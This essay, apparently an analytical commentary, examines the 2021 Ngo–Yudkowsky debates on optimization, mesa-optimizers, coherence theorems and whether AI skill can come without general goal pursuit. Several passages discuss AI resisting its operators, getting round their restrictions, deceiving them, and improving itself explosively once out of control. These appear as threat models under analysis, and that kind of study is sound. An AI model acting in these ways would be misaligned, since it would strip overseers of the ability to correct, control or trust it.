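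The measure also doesn't specify where the optimization happened. Yudkowsky pointed out that Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, while the chess computer had to work on every game. Similarly, most of the reflex's work happened during practice jumps, and the planner did much of its work just before jumping. One reader of the post objected that finding the highest of many peaks seems to take more ability than climbing a single hill, even when a random guess would do equally well in both landscapes. The reply was that this objection concerns the effort a particular method needs, which the measure was not meant to capture. Yudkowsky treated efficiency separately and defined intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains.

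A more serious difficulty is how to choose the set of possible outcomes. *How to measure optimisation power* asks what "a million random tries" means. If the robots' legs are too weak to reach more than 64 tiles, one could argue that landing on the mouse is worth only 6 bits, because the other 960 tiles were never possible. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* sets out the problem more formally, using a default distribution of what would happen if nobody acted or if someone took a standard action. Stating the default makes a calculation easier to check, but someone still has to choose it.

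Yudkowsky also thought it is useful to talk about optimization only when we can interfere with a system and fail to predict its steps, yet still predict where it will end up. A cat chasing a mouse round the furniture meets this condition, but a trick coin that always comes up heads doesn't. Although thirty heads in a row would score 30 bits for anyone who prefers heads, "the coin always comes up heads" explains the result without mentioning a goal.

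### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski argues that people use "optimization" for two very different kinds of process. A selection process can try out candidates, get feedback on each and discard the bad ones, so only its final choice matters. His main example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly proposes and scores solutions to a problem. A control process gets only one run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, must use its sensors to decide where to turn. It cannot fly ten routes and keep the best, and every turn affects which later turns are possible.

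The measure in bits is fairly clear for selection, because the candidates and the scoring rule are given and an observer can compare the final choice with a random one. For the missile, the observer has to decide which other flights were possible and what an unguided flight would look like. The observer may also have to infer the missile's goal, which may not be written down anywhere inside it. In the robot example, the planner has a list of 1,024 tiles in memory, but the reflex has no such list, so its 10 bits depend on an observer's judgement that it could have landed elsewhere.

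Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller during a game, because it cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by selecting among many candidates. Selection can also build controllers, as when natural selection produces plants, which Demski compares to very complicated thermostats. Ngo's cat, as Yudkowsky described it, is largely a controller shaped by evolution and learning, perhaps with some small searches inside. Ngo's footballer is controlling the ball, whatever selection went into his training.

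Demski tried several definitions but found counterexamples to them, and he did not claim to have found a sharp boundary. One commenter doubted that even natural selection fits, since earlier changes in organisms alter the environment in which later ones must succeed. Demski ended by asking whether the two words describe different ways of analysing a system instead of different systems. On that reading, one can study a chess program from the inside by following its search, or from the outside by watching how well it plays.

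Whether dribbling counts as search is therefore mostly a question of terminology. Ngo and Yudkowsky could both call it control and agree about everything the footballer does, but still disagree about how capable a controller can become without searching internally, and whether such a controller would be as dangerous as a planner.

### Optimization as internal search

Demski was responding to a definition of optimization that depends entirely on what happens inside a system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar items for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Good results alone do not make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched through possible designs,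 but the cap is not an optimizer because it does no searching itself. Similarly, according to the paper, training optimizes neural networks that classify images to make few errors, but most of these networks do not optimize anything themselves.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" focuses on cases where training produces a second optimizer. Training usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside a network to improve its score. Gradient descent is an optimizer under the paper's definition because it searches through possible settings of those numbers. If the resulting network also runs a search, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer. That network may search for something other than what training rewarded. The paper compares this to evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced people who sometimes choose to have no children.

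Under this definition, the robot that plans its jump is an optimizer and the one with a reflex is not, even though both score 10 bits. Plants are not optimizers either. The paper counts humans as optimizers, but probably no part of a human brain stores one explicit objective, so even humans, the leading example of a planner, fit the definition imperfectly. Hubinger said on the alignment research podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously hard to define.

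The narrow definition makes it possible to ask what the network is searching for, but it excludes systems that could do harm without searching. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, writing that their underlying worry is a system that pushes towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that internal search gives good reason to expect a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. Their maze example shows why it might not be necessary. If every door in training is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to approach red things. It could learn this as a simple reflex, without any search, and still go to the wrong place when the doors are blue.

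One of the paper's authors defended the choice in the comments on *Selection vs Control*, arguing that a system that selects will still look for high-scoring options when it meets an unfamiliar input, while a controller seems more likely to stop working. The author had little confidence in this argument, because a controller might behave consistently over a wide range of inputs, and behaviour causes the damage. Demski replied that a controller could contain a model of the world and a goal without doing any search. If developers tried to prevent mesa-optimizers by limiting the computing power available for internal search, the limit might not prevent such a controller.

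The same author doubted that controllers of this kind could handle very complicated tasks. A rocket might steer towards a fixed target by formula, but if it also had to identify a good target and evade countermeasures, a searching system would probably do better. Neither side had much evidence. The author noted that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played fairly complex games well without built-in search, but the author did not know whether they had learned to search internally. Their scores could not settle this, because the systems might have achieved them with or without searching.

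### Three meanings of "optimizing hard"

The participants in 2021 spoke of optimizing "hard", or of strong optimization, in at least three senses. In one sense, it meant that developers trained a network hard. Yudkowsky used this sense on 5 September when he warned that "when you optimize really hard on a thing", you get traits that merely went along with it in training.

A second sense of "optimizing" was strong internal search. Yudkowsky used it when he said that the danger of a plan lies in how hard the agent has to work to come up with it, meaning the work the finished system does. The third sense was a strong effect on the world. Soares used it when he asked whether AI systems would be "using their outputs to optimize the future", and Yudkowsky used it in his remark about lying on the ground and twitching.

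A system can optimize strongly in one of these senses and weakly in another. An image classifier may be trained extensively but do no search when it labels a photograph. A chess program may examine a vast number of positions but affect only the board. Yudkowsky's paperclip time machine would change the world enormously without any training, and without considering options as a planner does. An argument that begins with one sense and ends with another therefore needs a premise to connect them.

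Yudkowsky makes such an argument when he explains why training would find patterns that solve many subproblems together. When he told Ngo that "it depends on how hard you optimize", he meant how hard one trains, but his conclusion is about strong, general search inside the finished system. To get from strong training to that conclusion, he needs the premise that, among all the systems that would do well enough at a difficult task, training tends to reach one with general search before one without it.

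The premise is about likelihood. When Ngo summarized the view as saying that an AI "will need to be able to" search in a general and flexible way, Yudkowsky objected that very little is necessary across all possible designs. He was predicting what the first AGI that people can build would be like, based on his view that some ways of working are easier to arrive at than others. One capable system without general search would therefore not refute his prediction, though many such systems should count against it.

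Training alone does not establish the premise. A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes a "behavioral selection model" that separates two influences on which patterns of thought an AI develops. Training favours patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour, but some patterns are more likely than others from the start. If a general search and a collection of special tricks earn the same reward, which one the AI develops must depend on the second influence, or on tasks where one of them does better.

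Whether a system benefits from learning to search depends on its task. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, which presents a chapter of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, points out that simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a network gains nothing by learning to search, however long it trains on the game. Human ancestors, by contrast, seem to have benefited from search when surviving on the savanna. A system that can work out what to do has an advantage in a task with endless new situations, because no practical number of stored responses would cover them all.

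Yudkowsky's own example of the cat shows the limits of his premise. Evolution shaped the cat's ancestors for a very long time, and hunting requires a cat to solve many subproblems, such as stalking, timing a jump and judging distance. Yet he says the result was a collection of adjusted bits and pieces, without the imagination to plan across many domains. He could answer that humans evolved too, and that designing spacecraft is harder than catching mice. But then someone has to say in advance how hard a task must be before training on it produces general search. Without such a threshold, he could explain the lack of general search in any AI system by saying that its developers had not yet optimized hard enough.

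He suspected that even large amounts of gradient descent on large transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3, would not produce the general patterns he had in mind, and that some other design would end the world first, though he said he could be wrong. This guess makes his view less alarming about the language models of 2021, but it also means that their lack of general search was only weak evidence against his view.

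## Coherence and expected utility: what the theory claims and whether it predicts anything

Yudkowsky predicted that the many small adjustments made in training, each helpful for some particular task, would add up to a mind that pursues outcomes in general. One of his reasons came from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. A system wastes resources when its choices work against each other, so training that penalizes waste should make its choices consistent. Perfectly consistent choices look as if they came from a single set of goals.

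### The lost orange

In a simple version of Yudkowsky's example of wasteful choices, someone trades five oranges for two apples, and later trades the two apples for four oranges. Either trade might be sensible by itself, but together they leave the person with one orange fewer and nothing in return. Participants in the debate call choices coherent if they do not work against each other like this.

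Describing the trader's tastes with numbers leads to a contradiction. Let *u* be the trader's utility, a number that is higher the more the trader wants something. If the trader always picks the option with the higher utility, the first trade implies that *u*(2 apples) > *u*(5 oranges), and the second that *u*(4 oranges) > *u*(2 apples). Together they imply that *u*(4 oranges) > *u*(5 oranges), which is false if the trader prefers five oranges to four. But a trader who was tired of carrying oranges, or whose tastes had changed overnight, could make both trades without inconsistency, so an observer has to know what the trader wants before calling the trades a mistake.

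Most choices also involve uncertainty. The rule of expected utility is to weigh each possible outcome *o* of an action *a* by its probability, and to choose the action with the highest total:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*).

If each apple is worth 2.5 to the trader and each orange 1, an even chance of six apples or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so the trader should prefer it to seven oranges for certain. Yudkowsky thought the need to weigh outcomes explains why minds have a notion of probability. He told Ngo that people will lose money unless they give possible futures weights that determine how much they spend on preparing for each.

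He claimed that whenever training removes a loss like the missing orange, it makes some parts of the system consistent with each other. A system with enough of these local consistencies behaves approximately like one that maximizes expected utility, even if it does not calculate this sum and no part of it enforces consistency overall. He compared this to mathematical reasoning, in which fallible people manage to take steps that all point the same way, like the light in a laser. This account fits his description of the cat, whose many adjusted parts all help to catch the mouse.

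Readers of Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how coherence relates to consequentialism. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought they were distinct. A system with plenty of resources could be consequentialist but not very coherent, because it could reach its goal wastefully. Coherence might also occur where nothing pursues a result. His example was a conservative vector field, of which gravity is a familiar case. When a ball travels round a hilly circuit and returns to its starting point, it gains as much energy from gravity as it loses to it, so nobody can extract energy by sending it round repeatedly. The height of each place works rather like a utility.

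Ngo doubted this was a good example. He thought Yudkowsky had one underlying idea in mind, closely tied to expected utility, and recalled Yudkowsky saying he had switched to the word "consequentialism" mainly because people kept misunderstanding "expected utility maximisation". If Ngo was right, the argument about consequentialism was partly about expected utility under a simpler name. Yudkowsky said on 14 September that the simpler wording lost something. He had moved from "expected utility" to "consequentialism" and then to "navigating a path through time", and people still took him to mean conscious deliberation.

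### The agent that refuses money for honour

On 14 September Ngo asked what a person's utility function ranks. Yudkowsky answered that he could not convey the concept without exercises. One exercise would be to look at choices that supposedly cannot obey expected utility, work out how to take money from whoever makes them, and repeat this a few dozen times. Ngo gave the example of an agent whose concept of honour leads it to turn down offers of money.

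Yudkowsky thought that either honour is something "you can see as helping to navigate a path through time to a destination", or pressure to achieve other outcomes would not have produced it. A merchant who refuses a £100 bribe may be an example of the first possibility. If a reputation for honesty brings her an extra £20 a month, the refusal earns her £240 within a year. An observer can see what her honesty achieves even if she doesn't do this calculation or care about the money.

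Ngo objected that people often feel they must follow a principle, such as not killing, without regarding it as a means to anything else, although evolution produced the feeling. Yudkowsky called this a defect in people's insight into their own consequentialist structure, not a departure from it. Ngo then argued that evolution had shaped the structure for a different environment, so people could be consequentialists in a new one only by reflecting on it, or because the two environments were very similar. Yudkowsky replied that this was false, and that the pattern carries over because it is simple, much as someone can count sheep correctly without knowing why 2 + 2 = 4.

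Ngo and Yudkowsky then found that they had understood the word "you" differently. Ngo took it to mean the agent, which would require an honourable person to see honour as a means. Yudkowsky had meant someone observing the agent. He said it would not have occurred to him to credit anything short of a superintelligence with that much understanding of its own thoughts.

Once they had cleared this up, Ngo's objection that people do not see their principles as means no longer counted against Yudkowsky. Ngo's other point, that evolution shaped people for different surroundings, still does. Suppose someone offers the merchant a bribe that nobody will ever discover, and she still refuses. Her honesty now costs her £100 and does nothing for her reputation. An observer can say that she values honesty for its own sake, or that an instinct that used to benefit people is misfiring. Either way, her behaviour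 does not show a simple pattern of pursuing outcomes carrying over to a new situation. When Ngo asked whether the instinct not to kill was one of the simple patterns, Yudkowsky said it was not. He doubted that it was even universal, and recalled a figure of 40% for the share of deaths among Yanomami men in the Amazon caused by fights within the tribe.

Yudkowsky's account therefore needs a way to tell in advance which human habits belong to the simple pattern and which are by-products. Otherwise, an observer can explain honour as hidden consequentialism whenever it succeeds and as an accident of evolution whenever it fails. The mathematical argument has the same problem in a more exact form.

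### Whether coherent choices need dangerous goals

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky asks why anybody should care about expected utility, since an AI has no reason to follow a formalism just because some people invented it and it appears in textbooks. His answer relies on coherence theorems. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* illustrates them with an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which somebody who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland keeps paying for taxis and ends up back where they started. More generally, if no consistent ordering of preferences fits an agent's behaviour, the agent must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would have served it strictly better. A second class of theorems starts from choices or beliefs that already have certain consistent properties,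 and shows that some mathematical structure, such as a utility function, represents them.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the first claim in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He quotes several versions of it, including one in which any system either acts like an expected utility maximizer or "throws away resources in a pareto-suboptimal manner", meaning it could have had more of one thing without giving up any of another. He argues that no theorem establishes this. The well-known representation theorems belong to the second class, and they assume much of what the claim is supposed to prove.

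One of the assumptions is completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or to value them exactly equally. Suppose a traveller has no preference between a week in Rome with breakfast and a week hiking in Norway. She also has no preference between Norway and the same week in Rome without breakfast, but she prefers Rome with breakfast to Rome without it. No utility function fits her preferences, because if having no preference meant equal utility, both weeks in Rome would have the same utility as Norway, and so the same as each other.

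She could also be exploited if she swapped Rome with breakfast for Norway, and then Norway for Rome without breakfast. She can avoid this loss, still without a utility function, by following a rule like the one Thornley describes: never choose an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Since she gave up Rome with breakfast, she refuses Rome without it and goes to Norway.

The example refutes the claim that every agent without a utility function must be wasteful, but it is weaker evidence against a claim about what usually happens. A defender of Yudkowsky can point out that, after the traveller's first swap, the rule makes her act as if she preferred Norway to Rome without breakfast. As she makes more choices, the rule will fill more of the gaps in her preferences, and her behaviour may become hard to distinguish from that of someone with a complete ordering. The defender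 can also argue that training usually gives each result a single numerical score, so the training process itself has no gaps. That reply is weaker because, as "Risks from Learned Optimization" explains, a network may not adopt the score as its goal. A reader like Wentworth would add that Yudkowsky's essay never mentions the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the best-known representation theorem, so an attack on the theorem's axioms does not affect the essay's examples of waste. That is a fair defence of the examples, but they do not cover the traveller's case.

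Rohin Shah had raised a different objection in 2018, which would hold even if the theorems were as strong as Yudkowsky hoped. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives its core argument, that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. For example, let *u*(*h*) = 1 if *h* is the history in which the agent does exactly what it in fact does, and *u*(*h*) = 0 for all others. A robot that only twitches maximizes this function perfectly. We therefore can't predict whether a system will build factories or twitch if we know only that it maximizes expected utility.

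In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace illustrates Shah's argument with a trip to Paris. A traveller pays an airline to take her there, pays again to come home, and ends up where she began with less money. The airline could claim to have pumped money out of her, but she isn't worried, because she wanted the trip. Her behaviour matches that of Omohundro's taxi passenger if we consider only where she ends up, but not if we consider the whole history, which includes the trip she paid for.

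Someone who applies the theorems therefore has to choose what the utility function ranks. Plenty of sensible behaviour counts as incoherent if the function ranks only momentary states of the world, but no behaviour does if it can rank whole histories in any way. The same choice matters for whether a powerful system could value being open to correction. Yudkowsky seems to have been aware of the problem. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* he grants that pure logic does not prove that all apples have the same utility, since someone may prefer particular apples to others. His examples of waste first specify what the person wants, so they show that someone who wants oranges and trades in circles is getting fewer oranges, but not that anybody must want oranges.

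Grace replies to Shah that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. This is more plausible than a strict implication. An AI might tend to build machines but waste half its steel through conflicting decisions. If its developers, or the system itself, remove the conflicts, it will build more machines and be a more effective opponent to anyone who gets in its way. There is no such pressure on the twitching robot, because no change could make it better at twitching as it does. AI Impacts notes that the arguments only apply to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart.

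The theory thus gives Yudkowsky an account of how a system comes to pursue its existing goals more effectively, but not of where those goals come from. For that he relies on his view that training on very hard tasks favours general patterns for reaching outcomes. The theory also does not settle the scale of the goals. A chess program might become perfectly coherent about pieces and positions and still have no preferences about anything outside the board. Yudkowsky's argument that a system would resist its operators requires the system to be coherent about events in the world over long periods, which Ngo called being agentic.

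### Self-improvement as a precedent

Ngo opened the 14 September session with a more general reason to distrust arguments of this kind. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had argued that an AI able to improve its own design could become far more capable very quickly. By 2021 AI had advanced a great deal, but mostly because developers trained neural networks with more computing power. In his summary of the session, *3rd discussion*, Ngo says that Yudkowsky relied too much on one powerful abstraction in 2008 and took too little account of how such abstractions become messier in the real world. In both 2008 and 2021, according to Ngo, this led Yudkowsky to expect a jump from low to high levels of whatever the abstraction described, with little time for people to learn and prepare.

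Yudkowsky accepted that he had made a mistake but described it differently. He said his arguments about self-improvement had been correct about their subject, but something else had happened first. He compared this to a company that worries about how its app will handle a million users, then fails because it cannot hire enough programmers to write the app. The company failed because of a problem its analysis did not cover, not because the analysis was too neat for a messy world. Similarly, developers who made progress on a problem by applying 10,000 TPUs, Google's specialized AI chips, had found a route to powerful AI that did not involve self-improvement.

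The difference is real, although Ngo thought it was mainly semantic. Suppose an engineer correctly calculates that a bridge will carry 40-tonne lorries, but the town builds a tunnel instead. Her calculation is still correct, and she could use it for the next bridge. If she had also predicted that lorries would cross the river by bridge, she would have been wrong about that. People should then keep trusting her about whether bridges will hold, but be more careful about relying on her predictions of how lorries will cross rivers.

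Ngo made much the same point a few minutes later. He said that an argument about self-improvement becomes a forecast about AI only with the added premise that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. In his view, that premise was false in 2008, so the argument as a whole was wrong. Yudkowsky answered "Sure" and added that one lesson was to state such premises aloud. Ngo then said that the claims about consequentialism support a prediction of human extinction only with a similar premise, and that the prospect of another surprising revolution in AI makes the premise harder to believe, even if nobody knows what the revolution will be.

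Yudkowsky gave three answers. First, he said his earlier qualifications already left room for surprises. He called these "miracles", which Ngo had taken to mean events too unlikely to plan for. Second, he asked why the surprise should come at that particular point in his model. He said it is reasonable to expect some revolution, but expecting one that brings a specific benefit is like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball matches. Third, he said Ngo had misremembered the role of self-improvement. Yudkowsky had proposed it as a way for an already capable AI to go much further, not as the way AI would reach human-level generality. He still held that a sufficiently capable AI would improve itself explosively if people lost control of it.

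The third answer protects the original argument, since no AI in 2021 was capable enough to test it. The second is persuasive against anyone who counts on a helpful surprise. The surprise of deep learning was not obviously helpful, and in one respect it brought powerful AI closer. Yudkowsky had told Ngo in their first session that Hanson expected AI to need separate training for many domains, whereas GPT-3 generalized more, from a simpler design, than even Yudkowsky had argued.

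Ngo also had some support from Yudkowsky's own writing. Yudkowsky had written elsewhere that if AI could become very capable without redesigning itself, it was more plausible that the world would spend a while with interesting systems below superintelligence, though he was not sure this would help. Ngo thought the older argument about self-improvement had left out such a period. However, one precedent is weak support for a rule about abstractions, and Yudkowsky pointed out that consequentialism is a much simpler idea than self-improvement, with fewer places for it to go wrong. Ngo's comparison gives a reason to be less confident in the timing and circumstances of Yudkowsky's forecast, but it does not show a fault in the reasoning about consequentialist plans.

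After this exchange, Ngo said he was much less sure how far they disagreed about AI cognition. Yudkowsky thought they still disagreed: "There is something forbidden in my model that is not forbidden in yours."

### The demand for advance predictions

If Yudkowsky's theory forbids things that other theories allow, it should be testable. Ngo asked for successful predictions made with expected utility theory, and wondered whether its record in economics counted. Yudkowsky said this was far too narrow a view of utility and the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence. Evolution had trained "protein blobs" to run around the savanna, and they had also gone to the Moon. He took this as a sign that selection for one set of outcomes produces a general ability to reach others.

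Ngo repeated that he wanted predictions made in advance. Yudkowsky answered that the theory rarely yields new ones, because people had already made the same predictions for shallower reasons. He gave the example of evolutionary psychology, which explains human desires by their effects on reproduction and predicts that people will enjoy sex. A sceptic replies that everybody already knew that. Yudkowsky thought the sceptic was overlooking evidence for the theory, because if evolution had not shaped desires, organisms might just as well have wanted to roll down hills.

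The analogy shows that known facts can support a theory. The strength of that support depends on how much more likely the facts are if the theory is true than if it is false. If organisms could have wanted almost anything, their interest in reproduction is strong evidence that selection shaped what they want, regardless of when somebody first noticed it. Ngo accepted that fitting past data counts. But he pointed out that people have also misapplied evolutionary psychology, and that it is hard to tell who has done so without asking them for advance predictions. The broad theory can be right even if a particular story, such as one about why people like golf, is made up. Yudkowsky's forecast of disaster was also a particular story, so it could be wrong even if the broad theory was right.

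Yudkowsky's everyday predictions were even broader. He predicted that people want some things more than others, think some possibilities more likely than others, and tend to do what will probably get them what they want. These predictions are true, but they also follow from many rival accounts, including one on which people have habits of different strengths and hardly compare outcomes. The exact version of the theory rules more out, but economists have known since the 1950s that many people violate it when they choose between gambles. Everyday choice therefore supports the view that people weigh wants and likelihoods somehow. It gives little support to the claim that they multiply the two, as the formula requires, or to any forecast that depends on an AI following the formula closely.

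Yudkowsky's example of a regulation is stronger. If someone wants money and a new rule blocks their way of making it, the theory predicts that they will look for a way round the rule, whereas a creature of fixed habits would stop or carry on as before. This example also bears more directly on AI safety, because he expected a capable AI to look for ways round its operators' restrictions. But the evidence for it comes from people, who already want money in a wide range of circumstances, so it doesn't show whether training an AI to solve engineering problems gives it wants of that kind.

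Yudkowsky also predicted in advance that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to give weights to aspects of outcomes and to the paths that lead to them, and will roughly multiply those weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. Ngo replied that he was still asking for successful predictions, and in 2021 nobody could yet say whether this one was successful.

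Ngo said it would be very strange for a theory to make such strong claims about things nobody could yet check and none about things people could check. Yudkowsky answered that the theory made the same kind of claims about both. He said there were only two examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and humans, and the effects of both were already known. Anyone who refused to reason from them would still make forecasts, using some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought that having only two examples made it a serious omission that nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about them. He said that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they have already seen, and that testable predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this.

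Yudkowsky is right that a forecaster with two examples has to use them, and refusing to draw a conclusion would not make a hopeful forecast safer than a gloomy one. But Ngo wanted the missing tests to lower Yudkowsky's confidence, not to stop him from forecasting, and Yudkowsky said that they already had lowered it. He explained that if the subject were thermodynamics, he would simply say that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and there would be no debate. About AI he said only that things looked a certain way and that people should watch for surprises. He compared himself to a man lost in a forest, who does better to work out which way is north than to complain that he has no tested theory of forests. Ngo answered that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so the weaknesses of the theory that made them look lost were relevant.

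Soares suspected that Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about which conclusions a given set of observations permits. He thought this might be why Yudkowsky's probabilities became concentrated on a few outcomes and Ngo's did not. Neither wanted to pursue this, and they moved on to discussing governments.

### Bacteria, Atari and heat engines

Readers of Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to supply the predictions Ngo had asked for. Wentworth offered one about bacteria, but said he had seen no experimental results on it. A bacterium needs several resources, such as energy and amino acids, and can often convert one substance into another and back. He predicted that at any time one can assign values to all these substances such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

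A simple case shows what the prediction excludes. Suppose that a cell can turn substance A into B by spending a unit of energy, and that B can turn back into A for nothing. If both reactions run, the values have to satisfy

*v*(A) + *v*(energy) ≤ *v*(B) and *v*(B) ≤ *v*(A).

Adding the two gives *v*(energy) ≤ 0, which is impossible if energy is worth anything to the cell. The cell should therefore suppress one of the reactions. The reasoning is the same as in the example of the trader's orange. The result is fairly obvious with two substances, but Wentworth's claim covers networks of any size, where a wasteful cycle might be hard to spot.

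Wentworth expected exceptions, because a cell may burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to be able to respond quickly. He thought this would happen often in signaling networks. If the prediction failed somewhere, he expected to find that the cell was using the energy for something biologists had not noticed. Another reader, Adam Shimi, complained that this sounded as if a failed prediction would not count against the theory. Wentworth replied that if biologists investigated an exception and found no hidden use for the energy, that would be "a very big strike against expected utility theory".

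Ngo called this a very useful example, and it answers his charge that the theory makes no risky predictions. It is less useful for judging how dangerous AI will be. A bacterium that wastes no energy is coherent in Wentworth's sense, yet it makes no plans and has no goals beyond its immediate surroundings. If the prediction succeeded, it would show that selection removes waste, which was the less controversial half of Yudkowsky's argument.

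Another reader pointed to reinforcement learning, much of which relies on the Bellman equation. The equation requires the value of a situation to equal its immediate reward plus the value of the best situation a program can reach next. Suppose a move brings a reward of 1 and leads to a choice between situations worth 3 and 5. The situation before the move is then worth 1 + 5 = 6, and a program that had estimated 4 should raise its estimate. The program can start with random values and gradually make them consistent with each other, after which it will act optimally. DeepMind used a version of this method to play Atari games.

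Ngo said he would have to think about how far this supported Yudkowsky's use of the theory. Yudkowsky had himself dismissed a similar idea in the September conversation. When Ngo cited the central limit theorem as a success of probability theory, Yudkowsky asked whether he could then claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success for that theory. He thought the claim would be "cheap and indeed invalid", and would in any case have little to do with whether such things appear inside AGIs. He was right about AGIs, because the Atari program has consistent values only because its designers wrote the equation into its training, which is little evidence of what a system will develop when nobody writes it in.

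In the comments, Ngo explained why he had demanded advance predictions. Expected utility is well defined in a few artificial settings, he wrote, but outside them it may be only an evocative metaphor, and advance predictions are hard to produce from a metaphor. Similarly, he would not know how to answer somebody who asked how the theory of fluid dynamics was wrong about the economy. Money does flow, and markets can be turbulent, but nobody has said precisely what the theory would mean there.

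Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was conflating two kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity makes empirical claims, and people came to trust it through successes such as the discovery of Neptune. Probability theory and calculus are tools for reasoning, and it would be odd to ask Newton to prove that calculus was powerful before letting him apply it to planets. Yudkowsky thought the proper question was how anyone knows that the real thing "ends up looking like it's close to the abstraction". Ngo agreed that this was a good question, but said he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense, since it was in Yudkowsky's head and not in his.

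A remark about engines in the same comments shows why Yudkowsky's question matters. One reader wrote that thermodynamics forbids an engine more efficient than a Carnot engine, an ideal engine that runs on a difference in temperature. If someone showed him a better one, he would look for a hidden source of energy before he gave up thermodynamics. Another reader pointed out that the limit applies only to heat engines. An ideal engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300/600, or 50%, of its heat into work. An electric motor does not run on heat, and it can turn over 90% of its electrical energy into work. Applying the Carnot limit to the motor would be a mistake, even though the limit is as certain as anything in physics.

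Yudkowsky's critics can grant that expected utility is sound mathematics and still question whether the first powerful AI systems will resemble the agents it describes. A first test would be to give a trained system many different tasks and check whether it trades off time, accuracy and risk at consistent rates. If the rates matched even across tasks that were never combined in training, that would support Yudkowsky's claim that coherence is simple and generalizes widely. If the system were consistent within each familiar task but not between them, it would look more like a collection of separate skills.

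## Deep and shallow cognition: can skill be had without general goal pursuit

Ngo's optimism partly depended on an AI being able to have some skills without others. He thought developers might build an AI that understood the world much better than people do but was much less agentic, lacking large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. People could then use it for alignment research before anyone built something more dangerous. Yudkowsky thought Ngo underestimated how much doing science has in common with seizing power. He expected the first AI capable of one to be nearly capable of the other.

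### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky compared the two abilities to driving red cars and driving blue cars. A system that drives red cars has to steer, brake and judge distances, none of which depends on the car's colour. Developers might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they could not expect it to be unable to drive them just because it had never practised on one. Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to this comparison several times in their first two sessions, whenever Ngo described an AI that could do one thing but not another.

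The comparison is about what a system could easily do, regardless of what it has done so far. An AI that does science might go through its whole training without considering how to deceive its operators. Yudkowsky worried that it would already be able to deceive them if it ever started thinking about it. If so, people would be relying on the system not to use that ability.

He saw evidence of such overlap in the human brain, which has a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", even though people can design cars. He also suggested that early humans, who had evolved to model other minds in order to outwit each other, could turn the same ability on their own minds, and that this helped make their intelligence general.

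The example of differently painted cars illustrates a shared ability, but it doesn't show how much science shares with seizing power. Paint makes no difference to driving, so both cars take exactly the same skill. A car and a motorboat both have an engine and a steering wheel, but someone who has only driven cars doesn't know how to read a current or stop without brakes. Ngo's position depended on science and power-seeking being more like driving a car and driving a boat. When he asked Yudkowsky what science and power-seeking have in common, Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining it to anyone.

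Yudkowsky argued that people who do not know how an ability works will imagine it to be more separate from other abilities than it is. He later gave the example of someone who has never seen inside a watch and might think the minute hand and the second hand move for unrelated reasons, when in fact they share a battery and a timing mechanism. Ngo replied that ignorance can also make people lump different abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that somebody who knew nothing about eyes and ears would expect any mind that can see to be able to hear. Because ignorance can lead to either mistake, it does not favor either side of their disagreement.

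### What "shallow" means

Ngo's main example of skill separated from goal pursuit was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which could do some reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky replied that it had memorized a vast number of shallow patterns and was very unlike a human mind. Later in the session, Ngo imagined an AI with a "shallow" understanding of how to affect the world, and Yudkowsky asked what he meant by "shallow".

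They roughly agreed that a system's grasp of a subject is shallow if it handles examples like those in its training data but fails on ones slightly outside them. Suppose a system trains on every product of two two-digit numbers. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so it could memorize all 8,100 answers. It could then look up 27 × 18 = 486, but it would have no stored answer for 127 × 18. A system that had learned a general method would find the answer, 2,286.

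Yudkowsky gave the example of a model that can multiply 27 by 18 but can't give the area of a rectangle measuring 27 by 18 metres. He began to say that this would not surprise him in GPT-4, which did not yet exist. But he admitted that Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, had shown the two problems to be quite close together.

The test also doesn't specify how far outside its training a system has to fail. Yudkowsky recalled that a language model called Transformer-XL had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens, or pieces of words, and could handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by this factor of ten, but a factor of 100 would have surprised him a little. It would not have surprised Yudkowsky.

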